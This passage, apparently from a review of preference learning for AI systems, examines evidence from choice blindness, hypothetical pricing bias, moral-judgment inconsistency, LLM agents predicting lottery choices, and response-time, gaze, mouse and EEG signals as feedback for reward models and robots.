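The stocking study shows a bias across a group, but it doesn't show whose choices depended on position. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) studied individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

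People immediately noticed the swapped face in only 13% of 354 trials. The figure was no more than 26% even when the researchers counted everything people said in a later interview. Most people explained the choice they had not made as confidently and in as much detail as their real choices. Some praised a feature that only the substituted face had. Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. According to *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), studies up to then consistently found that only 20–35% of participants detected the manipulation.

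*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) reports evidence that people can notice a swapped choice without saying so. In its first experiment, 41 people chose between colour photographs on a computer, which later showed them the wrong photograph on eight trials. They objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. When the researchers afterwards explained the trick and asked which trials had been altered, people identified more, bringing the total to 92%. They rarely picked an unaltered trial, so they were not just guessing. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong photographs were part of it.

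The participants' pupils also widened after a swap whether or not they reported it. But the evidence was weaker in a second experiment, in which 23 people chose between black-and-white faces. They reported 60% of swaps at the time and 72% in all, and were worse at telling afterwards which trials had been altered. The original effect may therefore be partly real for faces, where people's preferences are often slight, and partly the result of politeness or confusion about what the experimenter wanted.

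Choice blindness is as much a problem for revealed preference as for stated judgments. Pointing to the more attractive face is both a choice and a judgment, and a person who accepts the other face seconds later may not have cared much which one they got. A developer could conclude more narrowly from the 2025 study that people who go along with a machine's mistake may have noticed it.

### When thinking about reasons changes the choice

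Asking people for reasons could also change the preference a system is trying to learn. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students rate strawberry jams and compared their ratings with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who rated the jams without this analysis. In a second study, 243 students chose between college courses. Students who analysed their reasons made choices that matched expert opinion less well than a control group's, as did students who rated every attribute of every course.

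Wilson and Schooler suggest that analysing reasons draws attention to the wrong criteria. A student who likes a jam's taste may find its texture easier to put into words, and then judge it by texture. Rating every attribute may instead make the options seem more alike.

Expert ratings may be a poor standard for judging these choices, because a student may not most enjoy the jam an expert prefers and may have good reasons for taking a course that experts rate poorly. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) concede that when people change their attitudes after giving reasons, the change is not necessarily harmful, and the new attitude might even be better informed and less impulsive. They expect such changes mainly when people know little about the subject, when their feelings conflict with their beliefs, or when a reason against their first view comes easily to mind.

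There seems to be no direct replication of the jam study. Researchers have paid more attention to the related claim that people choose better after a distraction than after careful thought, and *On making the right choice* describes the results of early attempts to replicate that claim as mixed. The jam study is a reason to be cautious about making users justify every rating, but it is not enough evidence to show that justified preferences are generally worse.

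### Prices people say they would pay

Economists have a simpler way to compare statements with choices. They ask some people what they would pay for something, and ask others, or the same people, to pay for it with real money. People usually name a higher price when the question is hypothetical, which economists call hypothetical bias.

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, combined 83 such comparisons from 28 studies, all of which asked for the hypothetical and the real price in the same way. The median ratio of hypothetical to real price was 1.35. At that ratio, a traveller who says a shorter layover is worth \$27 would pay about \$20. The mean ratio was 2.60 because a few studies found much larger gaps, up to a factor of 25. The bias also grew with the stated price. The researchers' model predicted almost no bias at \$10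 but a factor of two at \$32.50.

Other reviews give quite different averages:

| Review | Evidence | Average overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and Bijmolt, in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* | studies of consumer goods | 21% |
| *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* | 462 observations from 87 studies | a factor of two |
| *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* | 159 comparisons from 50 papers | a factor of 3.2 |

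The mix of goods probably explains some of this. People can check a guess about a kettle's price against what kettles cost, but few have ever paid for a cleaner river.

These results are stronger evidence against hypothetical questions than against asking people at all. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods overstated what people would pay by more than direct questions did. One such method is conjoint analysis, in which researchers infer a price from people's choices between imaginary products. Murphy and colleagues found less bias when people chose from options than when they named a price, but their group of choice methods was broader, and they warn that their results depend on how they set up the model. Inferring a price from choices may therefore not correct the overstatement if the choices have no consequences.

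Hypothetical bias would also distort rankings less than prices. If a traveller overstates the value of a short layover and of a window seat by the same factor, an assistant can still rank the two correctly, but it will overestimate what each is worth in money and tend to overspend.

### The same question, asked again

People also answer the same question differently on different days. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues studied this in *Moral Change or Noise?*, presented at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Their 404 participants each completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, they read about 60 pairs of imaginary patients and said which patient in each pair should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including their number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and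 past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session, with the patients and their features in a new order each time.

On average, people departed from their usual answer 6–20% of the time, depending on the comparison. An agent that knew every person's usual answer would therefore match only 80–94% of their actual answers. People were least consistent when the comparison involved many trade-offs, and somewhat less consistent when they took longer to answer.

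Keswani and colleagues also trained simple models on some of each person's answers and tested them on the rest. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable. For the least stable group, a model trained on one session usually became less accurate over time. This suggests that some of their inconsistency came from changes in how they decided rather than momentary carelessness.

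Some people relied on fewer features in later sessions. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they thought was important. An assistant should probably ignore the change if they were tired and follow it if they had thought it through, but their answers look the same in either case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well as their choices. Those reasons may be inaccurate, as Nisbett and Wilson found, though people may be better at reporting that they were tired than at explaining a preference between identical stockings.

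These answers were stated judgments about imaginary patients, from people who do not allocate kidneys. Real choices may be more consistent, but the study gives no reason to assume that people would choose the same way every time they faced the same case.

### Thirteen lotteries and a prompt

The lottery experiment by Ellis and Huang compared statements with choices more directly. They recruited American adults online and analysed data from 267 of them. Each person first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, such as a certain sum or a chance of a larger one. The screen showed the average payment, the risk and other summary figures for every lottery. People then spent at least a minute writing a prompt that described how they wanted an agent to choose, and they could look back at their 13 choices as they wrote.

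The researchers gave the choices to one agent and the prompt to another, both running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Each agent predicted what the person would choose from each of 13 new pairs. The person also made those choices, without knowing that the researchers would use them to score the agents. A random draw decided whether the person's bonus depended on their own decisions or on an agent's, so the person had a reason to choose carefully and to write a useful prompt.

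An agent with no information about the person matched 65% of the later decisions. The prompt raised this to 71% and the choices to 74%. Results were similar when Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The agent with the choices needed only two of the 13 to equal the prompt, provided they came from the harder questions or from those designed to reveal departures from standard theory. With choices from two easy questions, where one lottery was plainly better, it reached only 68%, because nearly everyone answers those the same way.

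Two choices could achieve this partly because lotteries are simple. Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model that describes each person mainly by how much they dislike risk, and it matched 75% of the later decisions. When a single number predicts behaviour that well, a couple of good questions can be enough to estimate it roughly. It would take more than two bookings to learn a traveller's preferences about price, layovers, airports and seats.

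### Why a better prompt closed the gap

Ellis and Huang argue that the prompt did worse mostly because people have difficulty putting their preferences into words. They had Claude write a new prompt for each person, based on that person's first 13 choices and the same instructions. An agent given this prompt matched 73% of later decisions, a rate statistically indistinguishable from that of the agent that saw the choices themselves.

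The AI-written prompts averaged 1,546 characters and the human ones 239. People wrote "highest" and "chance" much more often, while Claude favoured "expected" and "value". The quality of the writing also mattered. Prompts by GPT-5.4 did no better than people's own, but when GPT-5.4 acted on Claude's prompts, it matched 74%.

This shows that a prompt can contain the useful information in a set of choices, but not that people tried to convey the same information and failed. Claude wrote its prompts by summarising what people had done, whereas a person might describe how they would like to decide. Someone who writes "always take the higher average payment" and then repeatedly takes the safe option may be bad at describing their preferences, or may have described a standard they do not live up to. Prompts that resembled Claude's tended to have a smaller gap, but the resemblance explained only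 about 1% of the variation.

The written prompts also had two advantages, because people could consult their choices while writing and the researchers excluded six people whose prompts were useless. They had a disadvantage too, because people wrote only one prompt and had no chance to see how the agent interpreted it and then correct it.

### Differences between people

The agent with the choices did better for 46% of people, the agent with the prompt did better for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. When people had to pick one agent to act for them, 56% of those whose agents had not tied picked the better one, which was not significantly more than the 50% expected from guessing.

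Most people chose the agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, but their expectations were inaccurate. Those who picked the prompt-based agent expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who picked the choice-based agent greatly overestimated its advantage.

These results are less striking once you account for luck. The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions, or roughly three of the 13 for each person. Every question had two options, so whenever the agents disagreed, one of them was right. With three disagreements, one agent has to be right more often than the other. Most people would therefore have had a "better" agent even if neither source of information was better for them, and nobody could have predicted which. An average advantage of three percentage points is less than half a question per person.

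One difference between people was more systematic. Suppose someone prefers \$30 for certain to an 80% chance of \$40. If we divide both chances by four, the choice is between a 25% chance of \$30 and a 20% chance of \$40. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, they should still prefer the \$30:

$$u(30) > 0.8\,u(40) \quad \Rightarrow \quad 0.25\,u(30) > 0.2\,u(40)$$

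Here $u$ is how much the person values each sum. Many people switch to the \$40, a pattern related to the one Savage corrected in himself. Economists associate such patterns with Maurice Allais, who described them in 1953. Ellis and Huang gave each person four opportunities to show an Allais-type pattern or its reverse, and three-quarters showed at least one. Their statistical model implies these match rates:

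| Allais-type patterns | Agent with the prompt | Agent with the choices | Advantage of choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 78% | 1 point |
| 2 | 69% | 73% | 4 points |
| 4 | 61% | 68% | 7 points |

For people whose choices fitted the standard theory, the prompt was about as good as the choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that the others had more complicated preferences, which were harder to describe but still showed in their choices.

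Another explanation is that these people made mistakes and the agent learned to copy them. A person writing a prompt may leave out a habit they would not defend, which makes the prompt a worse guide to what they will do but a better guide to what they want. The experiment can't show whether such patterns are mistakes, because it scored the agents against people's later choices, which rewards copying the patterns either way. Researchers could test the two explanations by showing people their inconsistent choices, asking whether they wanted to change any, and scoring both agents against the revised set.

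When a user's choices and prompt led to different predictions, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. The two models could therefore make different decisions for the same user from the same information.

### From lotteries to clicks

Ellis and Huang's experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn about as much from a few well-chosen decisions as from a short prompt. It is much weaker evidence for learning from clicks or viewing time, because people in the experiment knew that their choices would instruct an agent, had money at stake, and saw the odds and prizes of both options before deciding. The agent also had a record of exactly which lottery they had turned down.

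Someone scrolling through a feed usually has none of these advantages. They click on a headline before reading the article, lose only a few seconds if the click was a mistake, and may not know that the system is learning from their clicks.

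## Response times, gaze and mouse movements as feedback

A comparison shows which of two options a person prefers, but not how strongly. People usually choose faster when their preference is strong, and software can easily record how long they take. Several research groups have therefore proposed adding response times to the comparisons that developers use to train reward models. Unlike reaction-time tests of attitudes, these methods time a direct choice between the options being evaluated.

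### How long a choice takes

Psychologists often describe a choice between two options with the drift–diffusion model. Suppose a traveller is comparing itineraries A and B. The traveller's evidence starts at zero, moves up when something favours A and down when something favours B. On average it drifts towards the better itinerary, but random noise also moves it up and down. The traveller books A when the evidence reaches an upper barrier and B when it reaches a lower one. A stronger preference makes the drift faster, so the evidence reaches a barrier sooner and noise is less likely to carry it to the wrong one.

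Let $r$ be the reward of A minus the reward of B, and $T$ the time the decision takes. Let $Y$ be the choice, coded as +1 for A and −1 for B, and put the barriers at +1 and −1. At the moment of choice the evidence is exactly at a barrier, so it equals $Y$. It also equals the drift so far, $rT$, plus noise that averages out to zero. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = r\,\mathbb{E}[T], \quad \text{so} \quad r = \frac{\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

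The reward difference is the mean choice divided by the mean decision time. For example, suppose the traveller picks A 98.2% of the time and B 1.8%. The mean choice is $0.982 - 0.018 = 0.964$. If decisions take 0.482 units of time on average, the reward difference is $0.964 / 0.482 = 2$.

The model also implies that the traveller picks A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2r})$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with the reward gap doubled. The two formulas together give these values:

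| Reward gap | Picks the better option | Mean time | Untimed choices worth one timed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 73.1% | 0.92 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 7 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.33 | 34 |

A gap of 2 is hard to tell from a gap of 3 by choices alone. In 100 choices, the traveller would pick the worse itinerary about twice with the smaller gap and probably not at all with the larger one. But the mean response time falls by almost a third from the smaller gap to the larger. The pattern reverses when preferences are weak. Between a gap of 0 and a gap of 0.5, the choice rate changes by 23 percentage points and the mean response time by only 8%.

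The last column follows from formulas in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, by Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025). They prove that the variance of the estimated rewards grows exponentially as the true rewards get larger if only choices are used, and much more slowly if response times are included.

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give the example of an online shop that offers products one at a time. Customers skip nearly everything, so their choices are almost all the same. But a customer probably likes a coat they skip instantly less than one they skip after a few seconds. In the paper's simulations, response times helped a good deal when preferences were strong, and helped little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

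Response times also partly solve the problem of the three canteen customers, who all chose cake on 73% of days. If the barriers are at $\pm a$, the identity becomes $r = a\,\mathbb{E}[Y]/\mathbb{E}[T]$, and the reliability $\beta$ in the noisy-choice formula equals $2a$. The customer who mildly prefers cake and chooses steadily should then take four times as long, on average, as the one who strongly prefers cake and chooses erratically, provided their evidence is equally noisy. But the customer who prefers fruit and systematically picks the wrong dish takes exactly as long as the one who mildly prefers cake, so response times cannot rule that person out.

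### One choice per comparison

The identity uses averages, but people who compare chatbot answers for a training set normally judge each pair only once. Dividing a single choice by a single response time gives a very poor estimate.

Sawarni and colleagues get around this by borrowing information from similar comparisons. They first train a rough reward model on choices alone, along with a model that predicts the average time for each pair. They then train the final reward model to make this quantity as small as possible on average:

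$$\big(Y - (T - t)\,\tilde{r} - r\,t\big)^2$$

Here $t$ is the predicted time, $\tilde{r}$ the rough reward gap and $r$ the final one. The middle term cancels most of any mistake in the predicted time. Without it, the formula would push $r\,t$ towards the observed choice, as the identity requires, and the mistake would carry over into the reward.

One simulation trained models on 2,000 comparisons. With high barriers, adding response times halved the error in the estimated rewards, from 20.2 to 10.1. With low barriers, the error fell from 13.1 to 9.3. Decisions improved less, because a model can be wrong about how much better one option is and still pick the better one. The average loss from picking the worse of two new options fell by 18% with high barriers and 15% with low ones.

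Sawarni and colleagues also used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 images made from text prompts. They treated the scores of an existing reward model as people's true rewards and generated both choices and response times with the drift–diffusion model, so they used neither the human judgments in the collection nor measured response times. The new method clearly beat training on choices alone. This shows that it works on realistic images if people decide the way the drift–diffusion model assumes, and that assumption most needs testing.

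### Raters who disagree

Developers usually pool comparisons from many anonymous raters, and the pooled choices can favor the answer that is worse on average, no matter how many are collected. Suppose 80% of raters slightly prefer answer A, by 0.5, and 20% strongly prefer answer B, by 3. A's average advantage over B is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 3 = -0.2$, so B is better on average. But A wins about 59% of the comparisons, so a standard reward model will score it higher.

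Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show how response times can recover the average. They derive a weight for each choice from how long it took, so that fast choices count for a lot and very slow ones for almost nothing. The average of the weighted choices approaches the true average gap as the data grow. Applying the simple identity to the whole group, by contrast, gives a gap of about +0.21 in this example, which still wrongly favours A. Their method needs only one choice from each rater and does not require identifying the raters. It did better than choice-only estimates on simulated data and on a data set of choices between earlier and later rewards.

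The method assumes that all raters have the same barriers. This assumption simplifies the mathematics and also allows a quick answer from one person to outweigh a slow answer from another. If some raters are quick by temperament, they will have more influence on the average than equally committed raters who like to take their time. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for raters with different barriers. They also point out that the standard data sets for training language models don't record response times, though it would be easy to start.

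### Times from real people

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, avoid assuming any exact relation between time and preference. They assume only that when the same person answers faster under similar conditions, the preference is probably stronger. Their method sorts each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to put the predicted gaps in the same order. For three comparisons with predicted gaps $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, in order of speed, the model assigns this order the probability

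$$\frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_2}}{e^{s_2}+e^{s_3}+1} \times \frac{e^{s_3}}{e^{s_3}+1}$$

and training makes the probability as high as possible. The 1 in each denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with no gap at all, which keeps the gaps positive. The last fraction is the ordinary Bradley–Terry formula, so a comparison with no recorded time can be used in the normal way. Since only the order matters, a rater who goes to make coffee in the middle of a comparison just moves it to the bottom of the list.

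With simulated times, this method needed 61–83% of the data to match the accuracy of ordinary training. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on MultiPref, a set of comparisons between chatbot answers with times recorded from 227 crowdworkers. The real times did not help, even though the method compared them only within one worker and among texts of similar length. They suggest that the task was the reason, because the recorded times also included rating the strength of each preference, judging several qualities separately and justifying the answers.

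Agreement among workers did work as a measure of preference strength on the same data. Four workers had judged each comparison, and when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how much the four agreed, the reward model gained 3.0 percentage points on a separate benchmark. The workers' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) report the most encouraging result with real response times in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*. They train a model to read a few examples of someone's choices and predict that person's next choice without retraining. They prove that a simplified version can't adapt correctly to every new person from choices alone, but can if it also gets response times. This limitation comes from the simplified model, which can apply only a fixed linear step to an average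 of the choices. Ordinary logistic regression would recover the same preferences from enough choices.

Their real data came from 42 people who each made 60–200 choices between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food at random from the pair they picked. Sun and colleagues held back a small group of people and tested the model on them:

| Example choices given | Accuracy without times | Accuracy with times |
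|---|---|---|
| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

These gains are useful, and the predictions were tested against real choices. But the participants had already rated every food from −10 to 10, and the model used those ratings to describe the options. Response times therefore improved predictions that already relied on stated judgments. In a simulation using the larger of two models, response times slightly reduced accuracy for people who resembled the training group, from 92.5% to 90.5%, but raised it from 69.4% to 87.5% for people who did not.

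### Other reasons for a slow answer

People can take in two snack foods at a glance, but they have to read two chatbot answers. Sawarni and colleagues call the time spent taking in the options non-decision time, and subtract it before applying the model. They show that a small error in this figure does little harm, but with text the error may not be small. If one unit of time in the table above is ten seconds, the times for gaps of 2 and 3 differ by 1.5 seconds, which is how long someone who reads four words a second takes to read six extra words. To separate reading from deciding, a system would have to know each person's reading speed and how hard they found each text.

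Distraction is easier to deal with. A message from a friend can add a minute to any comparison, but it is no more likely to arrive during a close decision than an easy one. Ranking the response times, or ignoring extremely long ones, removes much of the resulting error.

Caution is a more serious problem for learning people's values. Li and colleagues interpret the height of the barriers as a person's caution. A cautious person with a gap of 2 and barriers at $\pm 2$ takes 1.0 units of time on average, about as long as someone with barriers at $\pm 1$ who has no preference at all. A single timed answer can't distinguish the two, although many repeated choices could, because the cautious person would almost always choose the same option. People may also be most cautious when a choice matters most to them. Someone deciding which of two care homes would suit a parent may think for a week and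 then feel strongly about the answer.

The proposal to treat people as resource-rational implies the opposite, that choices people make after longer thought should get more weight. Both can be right, because someone may consider a choice carefully and still find the options nearly equal. In the study of kidney allocation, people were somewhat less consistent when they took longer, which gives the drift–diffusion model some support even for moral questions. But a developer who uses response time to measure the strength of a preference will give less weight to the answers people thought hardest about.

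The same method gives careless ratings too much weight. A rater who clicks after a glance looks like someone with a strong preference, and such clicks count most under the weighting of Echenique and colleagues. Random clicks would mostly cancel out, but raters' bias towards long answers is probably worse when they barely read them, so the training data could end up showing a strong preference for length.

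### Mouse tracks and webcams

Chatbot users rarely click on links in an answer, so chatbots mostly lack the click data that search engines use as feedback. But users read the answers and move a mouse while reading. In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) built a data set called IFLLM to find out how useful this behavior is as feedback. It contains 1,336 question-and-answer tasks completed by 59 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay.

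The workers picked a topic from Wikipedia and asked a chatbot at least three questions about it. In 695 of the tasks they saw answers from two chatbots side by side and said which they preferred. In the rest they saw one answer at a time. About ten times a second, the site recorded the mouse's position and used the worker's webcam to estimate where in the text they were looking.

Chang and colleagues turned these tracks into features, such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. They trained a random forest, which combines many simple decision trees, to predict the worker's stated preference from these features. Workers tended to spend longer on the answer they preferred and were more likely to finish it. A long time reading one answer therefore suggests that the person likes it, whereas in the drift–diffusion model a long time choosing between two answers suggests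 that their preference is weak.

Finally, Chang and colleagues used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models. An AI judge scored the models' answers out of 10 before and after this training.

| Source of preferences | Accuracy at predicting stated preference | Gain in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55% | 0.12 |
| Gaze | 61% | 0.11 |
| Mouse | 63% | 0.35 |
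| Gaze and mouse | 64% | 0.19 |
| Workers' stated preferences | (the criterion) | 0.11 |

The text-based models did little better than guessing, partly because all the chatbots were good and the workers knew little about the topics. Mouse movements were most informative for long answers, which people had to scroll through. For short answers, people often left the mouse still, and gaze was more helpful.

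The improvement from 55% to 64% is probably overstated. Chang and colleagues chose the 50 most useful features using all the data, including the comparisons on which they later tested the model. With every feature included, accuracy was 61%. In addition, 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks, and the researchers split the data by comparison, so the model was probably trained on other comparisons by the same people. Its accuracy for a new user could be lower.

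The effect on training is even harder to interpret. The most accurate predictor produced only about half the gain of the one that used the mouse alone, and Chang and colleagues suspect that it picked up noise from the webcam. More surprisingly, preferences predicted from mouse movements trained better models than the workers' stated preferences. But the predicted preferences came with confidence levels, which the training method used to emphasise the clear cases. The stated preferences had none, so Chang and colleagues trained on them with a different method. The result therefore doesn't show that mouse movements reveal preferences more accurately than stated judgments. A fair comparison would also have needed the workers' own confidence ratings.

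GPT-4.1-mini assigned the score for general quality, not for how well the answers suited the people who had asked. In a small check, pairs of human judges also favoured a model trained on behaviour over one trained on text. They read answers to only 30 questions, and their overall scores correlated at 0.25. The check used the model trained on both gaze and mouse movements, not the mouse-only version, which had gained the most.

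The workers also knew they had to rate each answer before asking their next question, which gave them a reason to read and compare both answers. Some of the features even included behavior recorded while they were filling in the ratings. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe may leave as soon as they find the oven temperature, and in that case a short visit would mean that the answer was good.

Mouse movements have no obvious meaning by themselves, so the random forest was trained to predict stated preferences from them. The same method can be used with other signals. Once trained, the model could label answers that nobody had rated, which would save money. But if the workers' ratings favoured confident mistakes, the model would learn to treat the mouse movements of people who liked those mistakes as signs of a good answer.

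### Eye tracking in the laboratory

Laboratory eye trackers can follow a reader's gaze from word to word, which webcams cannot do reliably. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) used one to record 24 people as they read pairs of chatbot answers. For each of 30 prompts, participants rated both answers in turn and then chose between them. They could skip subjects they knew too little about. The researchers found different reading patterns for the preferred and rejected answers. They also compared where people looked with the parts of the text to which language models give the most weight, and found a closer match for preferred answers.

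This data is cleaner than IFLLM's but comes from a narrower group, since every participant had at least a master's degree. They were reading answers to other people's questions. Like the workers in IFLLM, they knew while reading that they would have to choose, so neither study shows how people's eyes move when they read for their own purposes.

An earlier study, *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), reports large benefits from using predicted rather than recorded gaze. It gave a reward model an extra input: model predictions of how long a typical reader will look at each word. The accuracy of a reward model built on Llama 3 8B rose from 65.5% to 71.5% on one set of human preferences and from 53.3% to 62.4% on another.

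The predicted gaze depends only on text the reward model already had, so it can't contain information about what a particular reader liked. It may still help, because a gaze model trained on real readers has learned which words people find difficult or informative, and a small reward model might not learn this from a few thousand comparisons. But the improvement could also come from the extra trainable parts that handle the new input. Kaufmann and colleagues checked for a similar effect by training on random rankings, and training on scrambled gaze predictions would check for it here.

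The paper also argues that eye tracking, unlike questionnaires, "does not suffer from human biases", but IFLLM gives a reason to doubt this. Workers who saw two answers side by side concentrated on the opening words of the right one and the upper middle of the left one, and they read the left one faster. Their gaze depended on where the text was on the screen, much as shoppers' choices depended on where the stockings lay on the table. A system that learned from gaze would need to vary the layout, or it could mistake the effect of position for a preference.

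## Brain activity, facial expressions and other bodily reactions as feedback

People can decide where to move a mouse and, to some extent, where to look. They have much less control over a frown, a racing pulse or the brain's response to a mistake. Researchers who use these reactions as feedback hope to spare people the effort of giving ratings and to help those who cannot speak or press a button.

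### From a recording to a reward

Most of the experiments use electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp measure the brain's electrical activity. When someone notices their own mistake or a robot's, the recording usually shows a characteristic pattern of peaks, called an error-related potential, within about half a second.

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, describes how to turn it into a training signal. Researchers record people watching a robot and cut the recording into two-second windows, one for each event. They label each window according to whether the robot made an error. They then train a neural network, called a decoder, to estimate the probability $p_{\text{error}}$ that a window contains the brain's response to an error. The robot's reward is

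$$r = 1 - p_{\text{error}}$$

and the learning algorithm combines it with any other reward the task provides.

A decoder can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose it correctly classifies 74% of a robot's mistakes and 74% of its correct movements, and one movement in five is a mistake. It will correctly flag 14.8% of all movements and wrongly flag 20.8%, so most of its flags will be false alarms. But if the robot tries the same movement nine times and the decoder's errors are independent, the majority verdict will be right about 94% of the time. Repetition does not help if the decoder makes the same error every time, as it might if a movement is correct but always surprises people.

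### Correcting and training robots

In *Teaching brain-machine interfaces as an alternative paradigm to neuroprosthetics control* (2015), Iturrate, Chavarriaga and colleagues achieved about this accuracy with twelve people who watched a cursor, a simulated robot arm and a real one. After about 25 minutes of calibration, each device had to find a target that only the person knew. It learned from the decoded signals and reached the target 12–13 times in 100 movements, compared with about twice for random movements. The robot arms did about as well with targets that had not appeared during calibration.

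Other early results were more mixed. *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues) let people correct a robot choosing between two objects. The study recruited twelve people but analysed live control for only four. Even in a later analysis of all the recorded data, the decoder was right only 64% of the time, against 56% by chance. People reacted more strongly when the robot misread their first reaction, and decoding these second reactions was 74% accurate. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) reported 91% accuracy with seven people in a simulation where a robot learned what their gestures meant. In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), a decoder trained on one simple computer game also worked on others and sped up learning.

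*Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration*, a 2026 review by Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, found only thirteen suitable studies, all in laboratories. Average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87%, and the lowest figure came from a test with two people. In most of the studies, researchers programmed the robot to make mistakes in 20–35% of trials. The brain's response to errors was weaker in one study when people were also doing mental arithmetic, and in another when they were bored. This is a problem for feedback that is supposed to come from everyday use without extra effort, because people using a robot at home will often be busy or bored.

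Kim's thesis tested the method on a simulated arm that had to move a can without hitting obstacles, using EEG recordings from twelve people. Late in training, the arm's success rate depended heavily on the reward:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Finishing the task, with a penalty for collisions | 0% |
| The same, plus decoded EEG | 39% |
| The same, plus hand-designed guidance towards the best path | 54% |

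The twelve people had never watched this arm. Kim trained it by replaying recordings of them from an earlier experiment with a real robot. Presumably the simulation needed a rule for deciding which of the arm's movements to pair with a recorded reaction to an error. The experiment therefore shows that a noisy error signal can train a robot, but not that the signal conveyed what people wanted from this arm, such as keeping farther from obstacles.

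It is also unclear how much weight the brain signal should have. In Kim's thesis, the highest weight tested, 0.7, gave the best results. *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which the success rate rose from 22% without the signal to 37% at a weight of 0.3, then fell to 14% at 0.5. The results varied so much between runs that even this pattern is uncertain.

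### Infrared light and image generators

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy uses a headband that shines infrared light into the front of the head to track changes in blood flow. It tolerates movement better than EEG, but blood flow takes 5–7 seconds to respond. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) used it on 25 people as they watched or controlled a robot arm and two video game characters. Their decoders had an average F1 score of 67% for telling good performance from bad, and 46% for distinguishing three levels of performance. F1 combines the share of a decoder's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects. The decoders worked poorly on new people, but a small amount of data from the new person helped considerably.

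In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (2026), Santaniello, Brower and colleagues used brain recordings from 21 people to train a simulated arm. The arm learned faster when the decoded signal adjusted its Q-values, its running estimates of the reward each action will lead to. Adding the signal to the reward, as Kim did, made little or no difference. The gains shrank when the researchers added artificial noise to the decoder's output, which is good evidence that the decoded signal produced them. However, the labels recorded how close the arm's actions were to those of a near-optimal program, and the researchers acknowledge that the viewers may have judged the actions differently.

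In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used brain feedback to guide image generation. Ten people looked at AI-generated images and pressed a button to say whether they were satisfied. A decoder predicted their answers from EEG with 81% accuracy. In a second experiment, whenever the decoder detected dissatisfaction, a language model that can also process images rewrote the prompt and the image generator produced a new image. With GPT-4o's image generator, the share of satisfactory images rose from 65% to 92%.

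Zhang and colleagues compared the final images only with the first ones, so we cannot tell how much of the improvement came from the brain signal. If every attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, two attempts would satisfy people 88% of the time and three would satisfy them 96% of the time, provided the system stopped once they were satisfied. People could signal this by pressing a button. The system is intended for people who cannot press one, but all ten participants were healthy, and the researchers used the timing of their button presses to choose which two seconds of EEG to analyse.

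The decoder was also trained to recognize satisfaction using people's stated judgments as labels. Zhang and colleagues discarded trials in which someone changed their rating on a second look. Iturrate and colleagues did not ask for ratings, but told people to assess whether each movement was right or wrong. These signals are involuntary, but in both experiments people produced them while deliberately making judgments.

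### Faces and pulses

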